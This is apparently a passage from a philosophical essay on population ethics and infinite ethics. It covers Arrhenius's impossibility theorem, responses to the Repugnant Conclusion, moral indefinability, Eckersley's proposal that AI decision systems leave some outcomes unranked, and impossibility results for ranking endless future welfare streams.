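- *General Non-Extreme Priority*: For any level z, there are a number n > 0 and positive levels u > y such that n people at any one level from u upwards and one person at z are at least as good as n people at levels from 1 to y and one person at z + 1, whoever else exists.
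- *Non-Elitism*: For any levels x and y with x − 1 > y, there is a number n > 0 such that n + 1 people at x − 1 are at least as good as one person at x and n people at y, whoever else exists at levels from y to x.
- *Weak Non-Sadism*: There are a negative level x and a number n such that adding any number of people at any positive level is at least as good as adding n people at x, whoever else exists.
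- *Weak Quality Addition*: For any population X, there are a negative level x, positive levels u > y, and numbers n, m > 0 such that adding n people at any one level from u upwards to X is at least as good as adding m people at x and any number of people at levels from 1 to y.

(Each range from 1 to y must include at least three levels.)

The last condition replaces the demand to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Roughly, it requires that some number of excellent lives be at least as good as some number of horrible lives combined with any number of lives barely worth living. A person could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still accept this condition, but not if she ranks populations by total welfare. Ten people at 100 have a total welfare of 1,000, while ten people at −100 and 3,000 people at 1 have 2,000.

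Arrhenius's proof constructs five populations, each at least as good as the next:

| Population | Who is in it | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|---|
| P₁ | People at levels 1 and 2 | Non-Elitism, applied repeatedly |
| P₂ | As many people as in P₁, some very well off and the rest at 1 | Weak Non-Sadism |
| P₃ | The very well-off people from P₂, and a group in misery | General Non-Extreme Priority, applied repeatedly |
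| P₄ | Some of those very well-off people, and others at 3 | Weak Quality Addition, with General Non-Extreme Priority |
| P₅ | As many people as in P₁, all at 3 | |

By transitivity, P₁ is at least as good as P₅. But everyone in P₅ is better off than everyone in P₁, so Egalitarian Dominance implies the contradictory conclusion that P₅ is better. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives a shorter proof and corrects an apparent problem with this theorem.

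Arrhenius concludes that our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent, so at least one of them is false. He adds that, since a justified theory has to be consistent, it seems no moral theory can be justified. This second conclusion goes further than the theorem, because a person can revise her considered judgements, as Nora did about the bystander and the trolley. The theorem shows only that a person can't consistently keep all five conditions after reflection. It doesn't show which one she should give up, or that everyone who reflected well would give up the same one.

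More information wouldn't remove the contradiction, because the result holds even for someone who can measure and compare everyone's welfare perfectly. Hanna's fully informed adviser would face it too if he shared these convictions.

### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer thinks we should give up the belief that Z is worse than A. He proposes five questions for deciding whether to revise an intuition, and he answers yes to all five for this one. In his view, the belief conflicts with other firm and widely shared intuitions, a bias could explain it, several independent arguments count against it, it lacks support from other intuitions or from a theory, and there is a natural explanation of why the opposite might be true.

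He suspects several biases. People may imagine living in each world and prefer the one where they would be happier. They may also mistake a life slightly worth living for one slightly worse than nothing, and they are bad at adding up small amounts. Most people would guess that a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times, would be less than a hundred feet thick, when it would actually be about 18 million miles thick.

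Parfit (2016) replied that we can understand the belief that no number of such lives would be better, even if we can't adequately imagine very large numbers. That is true, but a belief we understand can still come from a bias. The version with 1,000 people is a partial test, because we can imagine a thousand people filling a concert hall. If someone still clearly prefers A, her preference can't be due to a failure to imagine huge numbers, though she may still be imagining which world she would rather live in.

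Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion still leaves her with other conflicts. If she accepts it because she ranks worlds by total welfare, she must also prefer the world with ten people at −100 and 3,000 at 1 over world A. If she gives suffering extra weight to avoid this, she must still reject at least one of Arrhenius's conditions.

### Giving up transitivity

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that "better than" isn't transitive. Z could then be better than A+, and A+ better than A, without Z being better than A. This would let us keep all three convictions about the worlds, but anyone whose preferences followed this ranking would be open to the money pump.

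Huemer adds an argument that involves no trading. Suppose there are four unrelated goods, with P better than Q, Q better than R, R better than S, and S better than P. P and R together should be better than Q and S together, because P is better than Q and R is better than S. But Q and S together should also be better than P and R together, because Q is better than R and S is better than P. Each pair is then better than the other.

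Arrhenius reports that he can restate his theorem in terms of what a person ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. The result is a situation in which every available action is wrong, so, as with the three flats, nobody can follow the verdict.

### Averages and thresholds

Other theories reject Benign Addition. One ranks worlds by average welfare, so A beats both A+ and Z. But adding one person at −10 to A would lower the average to 90, while adding ten people at 50 would lower it to 75, so the theory implies that it is better to create one miserable person than ten happy ones. Philosophers call this the *Sadistic Conclusion*.

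The average view doesn't entirely avoid the Repugnant Conclusion either. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that the view still leads to it when a large population with low welfare already exists. If a million people already exist at welfare 0, adding ten people at 100 raises the average to about 0.001, but adding 2,000 people at 1 raises it to about 0.002.

On *critical-level* views, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive level c. The value of a world is the sum of everyone's welfare after subtracting c from each. If c is 10, A is worth 10 × 90 = 900 and Z is worth 1,000 × −7 = −7,000, so A is better. However, a world containing only ten people at −100 is worth 10 × −110 = −1,100, so it is better than Z, even though everyone in Z has a life worth living. Subramanian (2023) discusses this kind of objection in *The Repugnant, the Sadistic,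 and Two ‘Despotic’ Conclusions in Population Ethics*.

*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) argues that a theory can avoid both conclusions and keep the standard axioms of population economics. But by Arrhenius's theorem, any theory with a transitive ranking must still violate at least one of his five conditions.

### Leaving gaps

A *critical-range* view replaces the single level with a range, such as 0 to 10. One world is better than another only if it is better for every value of c in the range. This works like Hanna's two utility functions. Broome has proposed a related theory in which the neutral level is vague.

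| | Value if c = 0 | Value if c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 |
| A+ | 2,000 | −8,000 |
| Z | 3,000 | −7,000 |
| Ten people at −100 | −1,000 | −1,100 |

Z is better than A+ throughout the range. But A is worse than the other two worlds at c = 0 and better at c = 10, so there is a gap between A and each of them. This view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because Z is no longer better than A. However, most people believe that A is better than Z, and this view doesn't imply that. It also leaves a gap between Z and the ten people in torment.

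If the range started at 3, A would be better than Z. But then, for every c in the range, a population of a thousand people at level 1 would be worse than the population of ten people in torment.

Late in his career, Parfit tried to use gaps to keep the belief that A is better. In a long series of populations, each might be slightly less happy but much larger than the one before. If each were also better than the one before, the final population, with lives barely worth living, would be better than the very happy first one. Parfit suggested that neighbouring populations are only "imprecisely equally good", because one has higher quality of life and the other has more people. Like parity, this relation isn't transitive, so the first population can still be better than the final one.

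Arrhenius thinks this might work if people lose the best things in life as the series goes on. But the final population could have just as much art, love and friendship as the first, and have lower welfare because its people suffer much more pain. It would then be less clear why the comparisons should be imprecise.

Allowing gaps in the ranking is also not enough to avoid Arrhenius's theorem, which already allows for them. Four of his conditions each require one population to be at least as good as another, so a gap between the two violates the condition.

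### Twenty-nine signatures

In 2021, twenty-nine philosophers, economists and demographers, including Zuber, Venkatesh and Broome, published *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* as a joint statement. They agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that the theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They also agree that the fact that the conclusion follows from many plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent.

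They don't claim the conclusion is true, and their reasons differ. Some think the intuition against it is unreliable. Others doubt that "a life worth living" means anything definite, or think a theory's implications for realistic populations matter more. In *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) also try to ease the worry that disagreement in population ethics leaves us seriously ignorant about which climate policies to pursue.

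Critics on an online forum complained that the statement relied on its signatories' reputations and added little argument. Spears (2021), a co-author, replied that it took a substantive position and that joint statements are common in interdisciplinary research. The critics are right that most of the arguments were old. But so many specialists would be unlikely to sign if the Repugnant Conclusion were as undeniably false as Egalitarian Dominance is true. Signing doesn't resolve the contradiction among the five conditions in Arrhenius's theorem, though, because none of them requires a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

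### Moral indefinability

In *Arguments for moral indefinability*, Ngo suggests relaxing our demands on theories instead. He argues that no ethical theory both gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma and has the virtues people want, such as simplicity, precision and freedom from arbitrariness.

The three worlds are one of his examples. When people look at the individual steps, they think adding happy people and making people more equal can't make things worse, but when they look at the whole of Z, it seems deeply inadequate. In another example, people think killing a child is terrible and not having one is fine, even when the outcomes are roughly the same. Yet they also think human extinction would be terrible, even if it happened because nobody had children.

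According to Ngo, moral intuitions evolved to help our ancestors coordinate, under pressures that sometimes conflicted, so there is little reason to expect principles based on them to give consistent answers about vast populations. Many moral concepts also have an open texture, meaning that their application to some cases is unsettled. In Hart's example, a rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles.

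The kind of theory Ngo has in mind could be incomplete and leave A and Z unranked. It could be vague, accepting the claim that more good lives are better but rejecting every precise version of it. Or it could set an arbitrary limit, for instance by applying Benign Addition only to worlds of up to 500 people.

Ngo would rather live with such flaws than accept intolerable conclusions. He takes seriously Parfit's view that secular ethics is young and may still progress. But he sees no principled reason why we should be able to complete it, except by raising future generations without the intuitions that prevent it, a prospect he finds horrifying.

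Giving up simplicity doesn't let a theory keep every conviction. Simplicity isn't one of Arrhenius's conditions, so even the most complicated theory has to violate one of them. But a theory with arbitrary limits can confine the violation to strange cases and keep the conviction for ordinary ones.

One commenter objected that Ngo has no clear reason to favour intuitions about cases over intuitions about theories. Some people want ethics to be simple and non-arbitrary as much as they want any particular verdict, and this may be what lets them commit to it fully. Ngo replied that "suffering is bad" is also a very strong intuition, and that the question is what such people would do if they had to choose. That seems right, but people could choose differently. The same commenter thought there was an earlier problem, because it isn't clear whether ethics is about helping others, cooperating with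 them or deciding how to live.

Another commenter asked how moral indefinability differs from morality being hard to define. If morality were only hard to define, an acceptable definition could still exist, but Ngo thinks none does. His argument from evolution makes his view plausible, but it doesn't rule out an acceptable theory that nobody has thought of yet. Arrhenius's theorem rules out such a theory only for people who refuse to give up any of the five conditions.

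A third objection was practical. Anyone powerful enough to shape the distant future will face these cases, so it may be better to settle them deliberately, even somewhat arbitrarily, than to leave them to chance. This is a reason to act on one answer, but not evidence that it is correct.

### Uncertain rankings

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies the theorems to machines that make important decisions about people's lives, such as a program that allocates doctors' time. He argues that such a machine shouldn't have a complete ranking of outcomes, because that would commit it to violating some strong moral intuition. He thinks it should instead leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or assign a probability to one outcome being better than another.

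He proves that a machine cannot respect the three convictions about A, A+ and Z by leaving only one gap in its ranking. If the only gap is between A and Z, the machine still ranks A+ above A and Z above A+, so by transitivity it ranks Z above A, and the gap disappears. A single gap in either of the other comparisons disappears in the same way, so the machine needs at least two. The critical-range view with a range from 0 to 10 has exactly two, between A and A+ and between A and Z.

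But a machine that leaves two of the three comparisons undecided affirms only one of the three convictions. It could have kept two by rejecting the third outright. It also has to choose which two comparisons to leave undecided, because any of the three convictions could be the one it keeps.

Eckersley's second result applies to a machine that is uncertain which ranking is right. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the three convictions, so the probabilities the machine gives to each being broken must add up to at least 1, and at least one probability must be a third or more. The machine can bring all three down to exactly a third by giving equal probability to the rankings Z, A+, A; A+, A, Z; and A, Z, A+. In a circle of five comparisons, this limit is a fifth.

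Eckersley suggests that a machine that reaches a gap could wait, ask a person, choose at random or look for an option that is clearly better, though he admits that none of these is ideal. His proposal is sensible for a machine whose designers disagree about population ethics, since it doesn't force one side's answer on everyone. But it manages the contradiction without removing it. A person who is sure that A+ is better than A won't think that a machine respects her conviction if it doesn't rank the two.

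### From contradiction to error theory

*A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* uses the same theorem to argue that no moral judgement is true. Its first premise is that if Arrhenius's conditions aren't all true, no moral judgement is true. Its second is that the conditions can't all be true, because they are inconsistent.

The first premise needs a defence, because one false belief doesn't usually make every other belief on a subject false. The paper rejects two defences. The first is that the conditions are as certain as 1 + 1 = 2, so if one is false, we can't trust any of our moral beliefs. That would show only that we lack moral knowledge, not that there are no moral truths. The second is that the conditions explain all other moral truths. They are too specific for that, and even if people did rely on them in this way, the right response might be to revise ordinary moral thinking.

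The paper's preferred defence is that the conditions are part of what "good" means. The philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argue that some moral claims are true because of the concepts in them, such as the claim that it is wrong, other things being equal, to humiliate people simply for pleasure. If all five of Arrhenius's conditions are part of the concept "good" in this way, the concept is contradictory, like "round square", and nothing is good.

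An obvious reply is that one of the conditions isn't part of the meaning of "good". The paper answers that we would also have to believe the condition is false, which might be as hard to accept as error theory. It also rejects the view that several consistent theories, each dropping a different condition, are equally correct, because each would deny something that seems obvious. A third reply is to replace "good" with a new, consistent concept. The paper calls this unsatisfactory but says it is hard to explain why.

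The paper acknowledges that its argument depends on two unproven assumptions: that some substantive moral claims are conceptual truths, and that some of these contradict each other. It defends the second mainly with the example of Egalitarian Dominance, which hardly anyone would deny. But people who rank worlds by total welfare deny Weak Quality Addition, and they don't seem to misunderstand the word "good". A defender of the paper could reply that these people are able to see that the condition is true, but a bad theory has misled them. That reply is too convenient, because it could protect any moral conviction from people who sincerely reject it.

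Knutsson disagrees with the claim that population ethics has no satisfactory theory. He traces much of the disagreement to differences in people's judgements and background ideas, such as whether a satisfactory theory must let one person's happiness make up for another's suffering. If both sides understand the word "good", they disagree about which populations are good. Someone who holds all five of Arrhenius's convictions can become consistent by changing her mind about one.

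## Endless futures: complete rankings that exist but cannot be specified

Endless futures raise a different difficulty from Arrhenius's theorem. Some complete rankings of these futures satisfy two modest principles, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can specify such a ranking.

### Two modest principles

Suppose humanity never dies out, and write the future as an endless list of numbers, one for the welfare of each generation. Adding up the numbers often doesn't help. The lists 1, 1, 1, … and 2, 2, 2, … both add up to infinity, although the second is better for everyone. Economists therefore start from principles instead of totals:

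- *Strong Pareto*: If one future is better than another for at least one generation and worse for none, it is better.
- *Finite anonymity*: If two futures differ only because finitely many generations have exchanged welfare levels, they are equally good.

Finite anonymity is a way of being impartial between generations. The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that people discount later enjoyments only from "weakness of the imagination".

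Together the principles rank many pairs, but not these two futures:

- Odd: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- Even: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

Odd is better for infinitely many generations and worse for infinitely many others. Exchanging finitely many welfare levels doesn't help rank the two lists, because each would still be better for some generations.

One could argue that Odd is better, because its running totals (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, …) never fall behind Even's (0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …). One could also call it a tie, because swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on forever turns Odd into Even. But a tie conflicts with *stationarity*, the principle that adding the same first generation to two futures doesn't change how they compare. If we put a 0 in front of each list, Odd becomes Even, and Even becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. If Odd and Even were equally good, all three futures would be. But the third is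 Odd with the first 1 replaced by 0, so it must be worse than Odd.

### A complete ranking exists

Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that some complete ranking satisfies both principles. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, sketches the argument. It starts with an incomplete ranking, in which one future is better than another if some finite reshuffling of the first is better than the second by strong Pareto. Szpilrajn's theorem then guarantees that this ranking can be extended to a complete one.

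There are too many endless futures to put in a list, even an endless one, so the proof can't fill one gap at a time. It relies instead on the *axiom of choice*, which states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member of each. In Bertrand Russell's illustration, someone with infinitely many pairs of shoes can give a rule for picking one from each pair, such as "take the left shoe". With infinitely many pairs of identical socks, there is no such rule, but the axiom implies that a selection still exists.

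### No numbers can represent it

In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no function that respects both principles can give each endless future a real number, with higher numbers for better futures. This is true even if the only welfare levels are 0 and 1.

This is because there are far more real numbers than fractions. The fractions between 0 and 1 fit in an endless list, so we can assign one to each generation. For any real number p between 0 and 1, let F(p) be the future in which the generations with fractions below p have welfare 1 and the rest have 0. Let F⁺(p) be the same future with one more generation raised to 1. By strong Pareto, F⁺(p) gets a higher number than F(p), so there is an interval between the two numbers.

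If q is larger than p, then F(q) has infinitely many more generations at 1 than F(p). After at most one exchange, F(q) is therefore better than F⁺(p) by strong Pareto, so the intervals for p and q don't overlap. Every interval contains a fraction, so each real number p would need a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

A person could rank outcomes without assigning them numbers, for example by comparing health first and using wealth only to break ties. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, points out that rankings of this kind can be complete even though no numerical function represents them. However, anyone can state and follow the rule about health and wealth, which is impossible for Svensson's ranking.

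### Why nobody can write it down

Zame's proof is easiest to follow as a question about chance. Suppose a complete ranking satisfies both principles. We create two random futures by tossing a fair coin for every generation in each, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. What is the probability that the ranking places the first future above the second?

Reshuffling finitely many generations in either future never changes which is better, so a standard theorem of probability implies that the first future is better with probability either 0 or 1. The same holds for the second. Each is equally likely to be better, and the probabilities can't both be 1, so both must be 0. Two random futures would then almost certainly be equally good.

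Suppose a future A ties with almost all the others. We generate another future, B, by tossing coins, and make a copy, B′, with the first toss reversed. B and B′ are both random, so both almost certainly tie with A, and therefore with each other. But they differ for exactly one generation, so by strong Pareto one of them is better.

The original question therefore has no answer. The set of pairs in which the first future is better has no probability, not even 0. Mathematicians call such a set *non-measurable*. In 1970, Robert Solovay showed that if we replace the axiom of choice with a weaker axiom, the usual axioms of set theory can hold without any non-measurable sets of real numbers. The weaker axiom is enough for almost all of economics and classical analysis, but it isn't enough to prove that a ranking like Svensson's exists. Using another of Solovay's results, Zame proved that even with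 the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a ranking and prove from the standard axioms that it is complete and transitive and satisfies both principles.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. He uses an endless list of cut points to divide the generations into alternating blocks. Cuts at 1, 2, 3 and so on separate the odd generations from the even ones. A complete ranking settles whether it is better for the first or the second set of blocks to have welfare 1, so it sorts every list of cuts into one of two classes. Lauwers shows that deleting suitable cuts from any list moves it into the other class. A sorting with this property is called a *non-Ramsey set*, and mathematicians already knew that they couldn't construct one without something like the axiom of choice. Lauwers borrows the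 mathematician Hermann Weyl's comparison of such a proof to a report that a treasure exists, with no indication of where it is.

Zame wrongly stated that almost all pairs of futures would have to be tied or unranked, which would have made these rankings nearly useless anyway. In a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Greinecker and Nielsen adjust Svensson's construction to get a ranking with hardly any ties. They confirm that Zame's other theorems are correct.

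To state a ranking, a person has to give a rule in finitely many words that determines which of any two futures is better. Zame's theorem leaves open whether some rule has all the required properties, but nobody could prove from the standard axioms that it did. The same limit applies to a ranking reached by reasoning, because if she applied principles she could state to judgements she could list, the principles and judgements together would define the ranking.

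She would instead have to make infinitely many choices that no principle guides. Railton's A+ has unlimited powers of thought, so perhaps he could make them. But a second A+ could make them differently without any mistake, and neither could fully explain to A what he had chosen.

### Rankings that can be written down

Weaker principles sometimes allow an explicit ranking. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026) only requires a future to rank higher when it is worse for no generation and better for all but finitely many. If the possible welfare levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the future with fewer generations at level 1 is better. If both have the same finite number, the comparison moves to the next level, and so on. If both have infinitely many generations at the level being compared, they tie. Dubey and Laguzzi also represent this ranking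 with a single number for each future, which Basu and Mitra had shown to be impossible under strong Pareto.

The drawback is that many improvements make no difference. The future 2, 1, 2, 1, … ties with 1, 1, 1, 1, … because both have infinitely many generations at level 1, even though infinitely many generations are better off in the first and none are worse off.

The method also works only on certain scales of welfare. Dubey and Laguzzi prove that a numerical ranking of this kind exists if and only if the scale contains no chain of levels with neither a lowest nor a highest member. The whole numbers from 1 upwards meet this condition, but a scale with every value between 0 and 1 does not, because it contains …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. On scales that fail the condition, complete rankings that satisfy finite anonymity and Dubey and Laguzzi's weaker Pareto principle still exist, but again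 nobody can construct one.

We can also keep strong Pareto and replace anonymity. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) uses a principle that favours reducing inequality between two generations, and gives an explicit complete ranking for scales like 1, 2, 3, …, on which every set of levels has a lowest member.

### Rearranging everyone

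Finite anonymity may be too weak to express impartiality. If it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, it is unclear why exchanges should be limited to finitely many people. Under *full anonymity*, two futures are equally good if some rearrangement of welfare levels among people, even an infinite one, turns one into the other.

Full anonymity contradicts strong Pareto. Imagine a row of people, one for every integer. Those with positive numbers have welfare 1 and everyone else has welfare 0. Then person 0's welfare rises from 0 to 1.

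| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| After | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

Someone is better off and nobody is worse off, so by strong Pareto the change is an improvement. But the second pattern is just the first shifted one place to the left, so by full anonymity the two are equally good. Askell adapts a more striking case from Hamkins and Montero, in which each person's welfare equals his number. If everyone gains 1, every person is better off, but the pattern again only shifts by one place.

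No ranking can satisfy contradictory principles, even with the axiom of choice. *A Complete and Strongly Anonymous Leximin Relation on Infinite Streams* presents a ranking that is complete and fully anonymous, but only because it ignores the welfare of some generations.

A weaker form of impartiality requires only that relabelling the people in both futures in the same way doesn't change how the futures compare. Goodman and Lederman (2024) call this *permutation invariance* in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*. Some incomplete rankings satisfy both permutation invariance and strong Pareto, but the paper gives a short proof of Askell's result that no complete ranking does. We can run the proof on Odd and Even.

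If we exchange the odd and even generations, Odd becomes Even and Even becomes Odd. So if Odd were better, Even would be better too, which is impossible, and the same reasoning shows that Even isn't better. Suppose then that they are equally good. Let Odd⁻ be 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which is Odd with the first generation at 0. Odd is better than Odd⁻, so Even must be too. But exchanging generation 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on turns Even into Odd⁻ and Odd⁻ into Even, so Odd⁻ must also be better than Even, which is a contradiction. Odd and Even therefore aren't equally good either, and the ranking is incomplete.

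Askell shows that such gaps are widespread. They also arise between futures whose populations overlap only partly or not at all, and differences in where or when people live can't close them. She takes this to mean that most infinite worlds are incomparable.

Goodman and Lederman work out which futures can still be ranked if we add an assumption about mixing futures and consider only futures with finitely many different welfare levels. The fullest ranking their principles then allow leaves two futures unranked exactly when infinitely many people do better in each than in the other. It therefore can't rank 1,000,000, 0, 1,000,000, 0, … above Even. But if an act affects only finitely many people, their gains and losses determine whether it makes the future better. Rescuing someone from a pond is still an improvement, unless the rescue goes on to help infinitely many people and harm infinitely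 many others.

### What the ways out cost

Discounting gives the simplest complete ranking. If each generation counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, Odd is worth 5.26 and Even 4.74. But generation 23 then counts for less than a tenth as much as generation 1, so one point of welfare now outweighs ten points for them. (Discounting for the chance that a generation will never exist is easier to defend, but it doesn't help with futures that are certain to be endless.)

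Discounting can also fail to produce finite totals. *On infinite ethics* points out that welfare might grow as fast as the weights shrink. If welfare doubles whenever the weight halves, each generation adds the same amount and the total is infinite. Making everyone a million times better off leaves the total infinite, so comparing totals doesn't rank that future as better.

One can also give up infinite rearrangements without discounting. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, so that 2 + 2 + 2 + … is exactly twice 1 + 1 + 1 + …. It represents an infinite sum by its running totals. Odd's running total is ahead of Even's by 1, 0, 1, 0, …, and turning this into a single number requires deciding whether the odd or the even positions count. An *ultrafilter* makes every such decision at once, but proving that one exists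 requires the axiom of choice, and nobody can specify one in finitely many words.

Ord therefore accepts only the comparisons that are the same for every ultrafilter. Odd is at least as good as Even, but it is indeterminate whether Odd is better, or whether the future 1, −2, 3, −4, … is better than an endless row of zeros. But if someone in that future gains 7 points, the total rises by exactly 7 for every ultrafilter. This approach keeps strong Pareto and covers many more cases than permutation invariance allows, but it requires a privileged order. Such an order is natural for generations but not for infinitely many people spread through space.

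*Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) goes further in giving up impartiality, arguing that a rational person who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many people must care about some of them more than others. It concludes that, on this approach, value is relative to the person doing the valuing.

Accepting the gaps also has a drawback, which *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) shows using lotteries. Suppose Hanna and her friend Mia have the same gap between law (L) and music (M), and both prefer better-paid law (L+) to L.

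| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Both get L | Both get M |
| Lottery 2 | Hanna gets L+, Mia gets M | Hanna gets M, Mia gets L+ |

Lottery 2 is better for each friend, since it replaces a 50 percent chance of L with a 50 percent chance of L+. But neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of Lottery 1, because at least one friend always ends up with a career that isn't comparable to the alternative. An earlier version of the paper, *Share the Sugar* (2024), describes the two conflicting principles. The first is that a lottery is better if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. The second is that a lottery can be better only if one of its outcomes is better than one of the other lottery's outcomes.

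The argument also applies to gaps between benefits for different infinite populations. Someone who represents these gaps with several utility functions can give up the principle about outcomes. If we add up the friends' utilities, Lottery 2 averages 111 on u₁ and 91 on u₂, while Lottery 1 averages 110 and 90. I think giving up the principle is acceptable, though she may then prefer a lottery without preferring any of its results.

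Finally, one can deny that infinite cases matter. Marginal Revolution's *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), a blog post about Askell's dissertation, suggests that if all infinite scenarios are incomparable, the finite ones can settle what to do. This would work if incomparable scenarios cancelled out as ties do, but they don't. If two utility functions disagree enormously about a scenario with a 1 percent chance, they can also disagree about the whole choice, even if they agree about the other 99 percent.

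We also cannot rule out infinite scenarios. Askell notes that current measurements of the curvature of space are consistent with an infinite universe containing infinitely many people. Tarsney and Wilkinson add, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, that even the possibility of an infinite future makes the expected total value of every option infinite or undefined. A person could reasonably ignore this when choosing a flat, but then her system covers only finite cases and is incomplete.

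### Complete rankings with no best option

Even an explicit complete ranking doesn't always settle what to do. Suppose there are infinitely many sick people, and a genie offers to cure any whole number of them that Ida names. More cures are always better, so her ranking has no gaps or circles and is easy to state. But whatever number she names, a higher one would have been better. The rule that permits an option only if no available option is better therefore forbids every number, just as it forbade every flat in Ines's circle, even though Ida's preferences are consistent.

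In *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas*, Killoren (2012) calls a situation a *moral knot* if a person can't avoid violating at least one of her absolute obligations. He argues that some choices like Ida's are knots. If so, a moral system could have a verdict on every option and still permit none of them.

She could instead adopt a rule that permits any number that is high enough. Her ranking doesn't supply a threshold, so she has to choose one, and it is hard to explain why a million cures would be enough if 999,999 weren't.

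Sometimes the choice of threshold hardly matters. If naming n gave one person a welfare of 1 − 1/n, there would still be no best number, but naming a million would leave at most a millionth of a point to gain. With the cures, no number comes close to being best, because Ida could always have saved another million people by naming a higher one.
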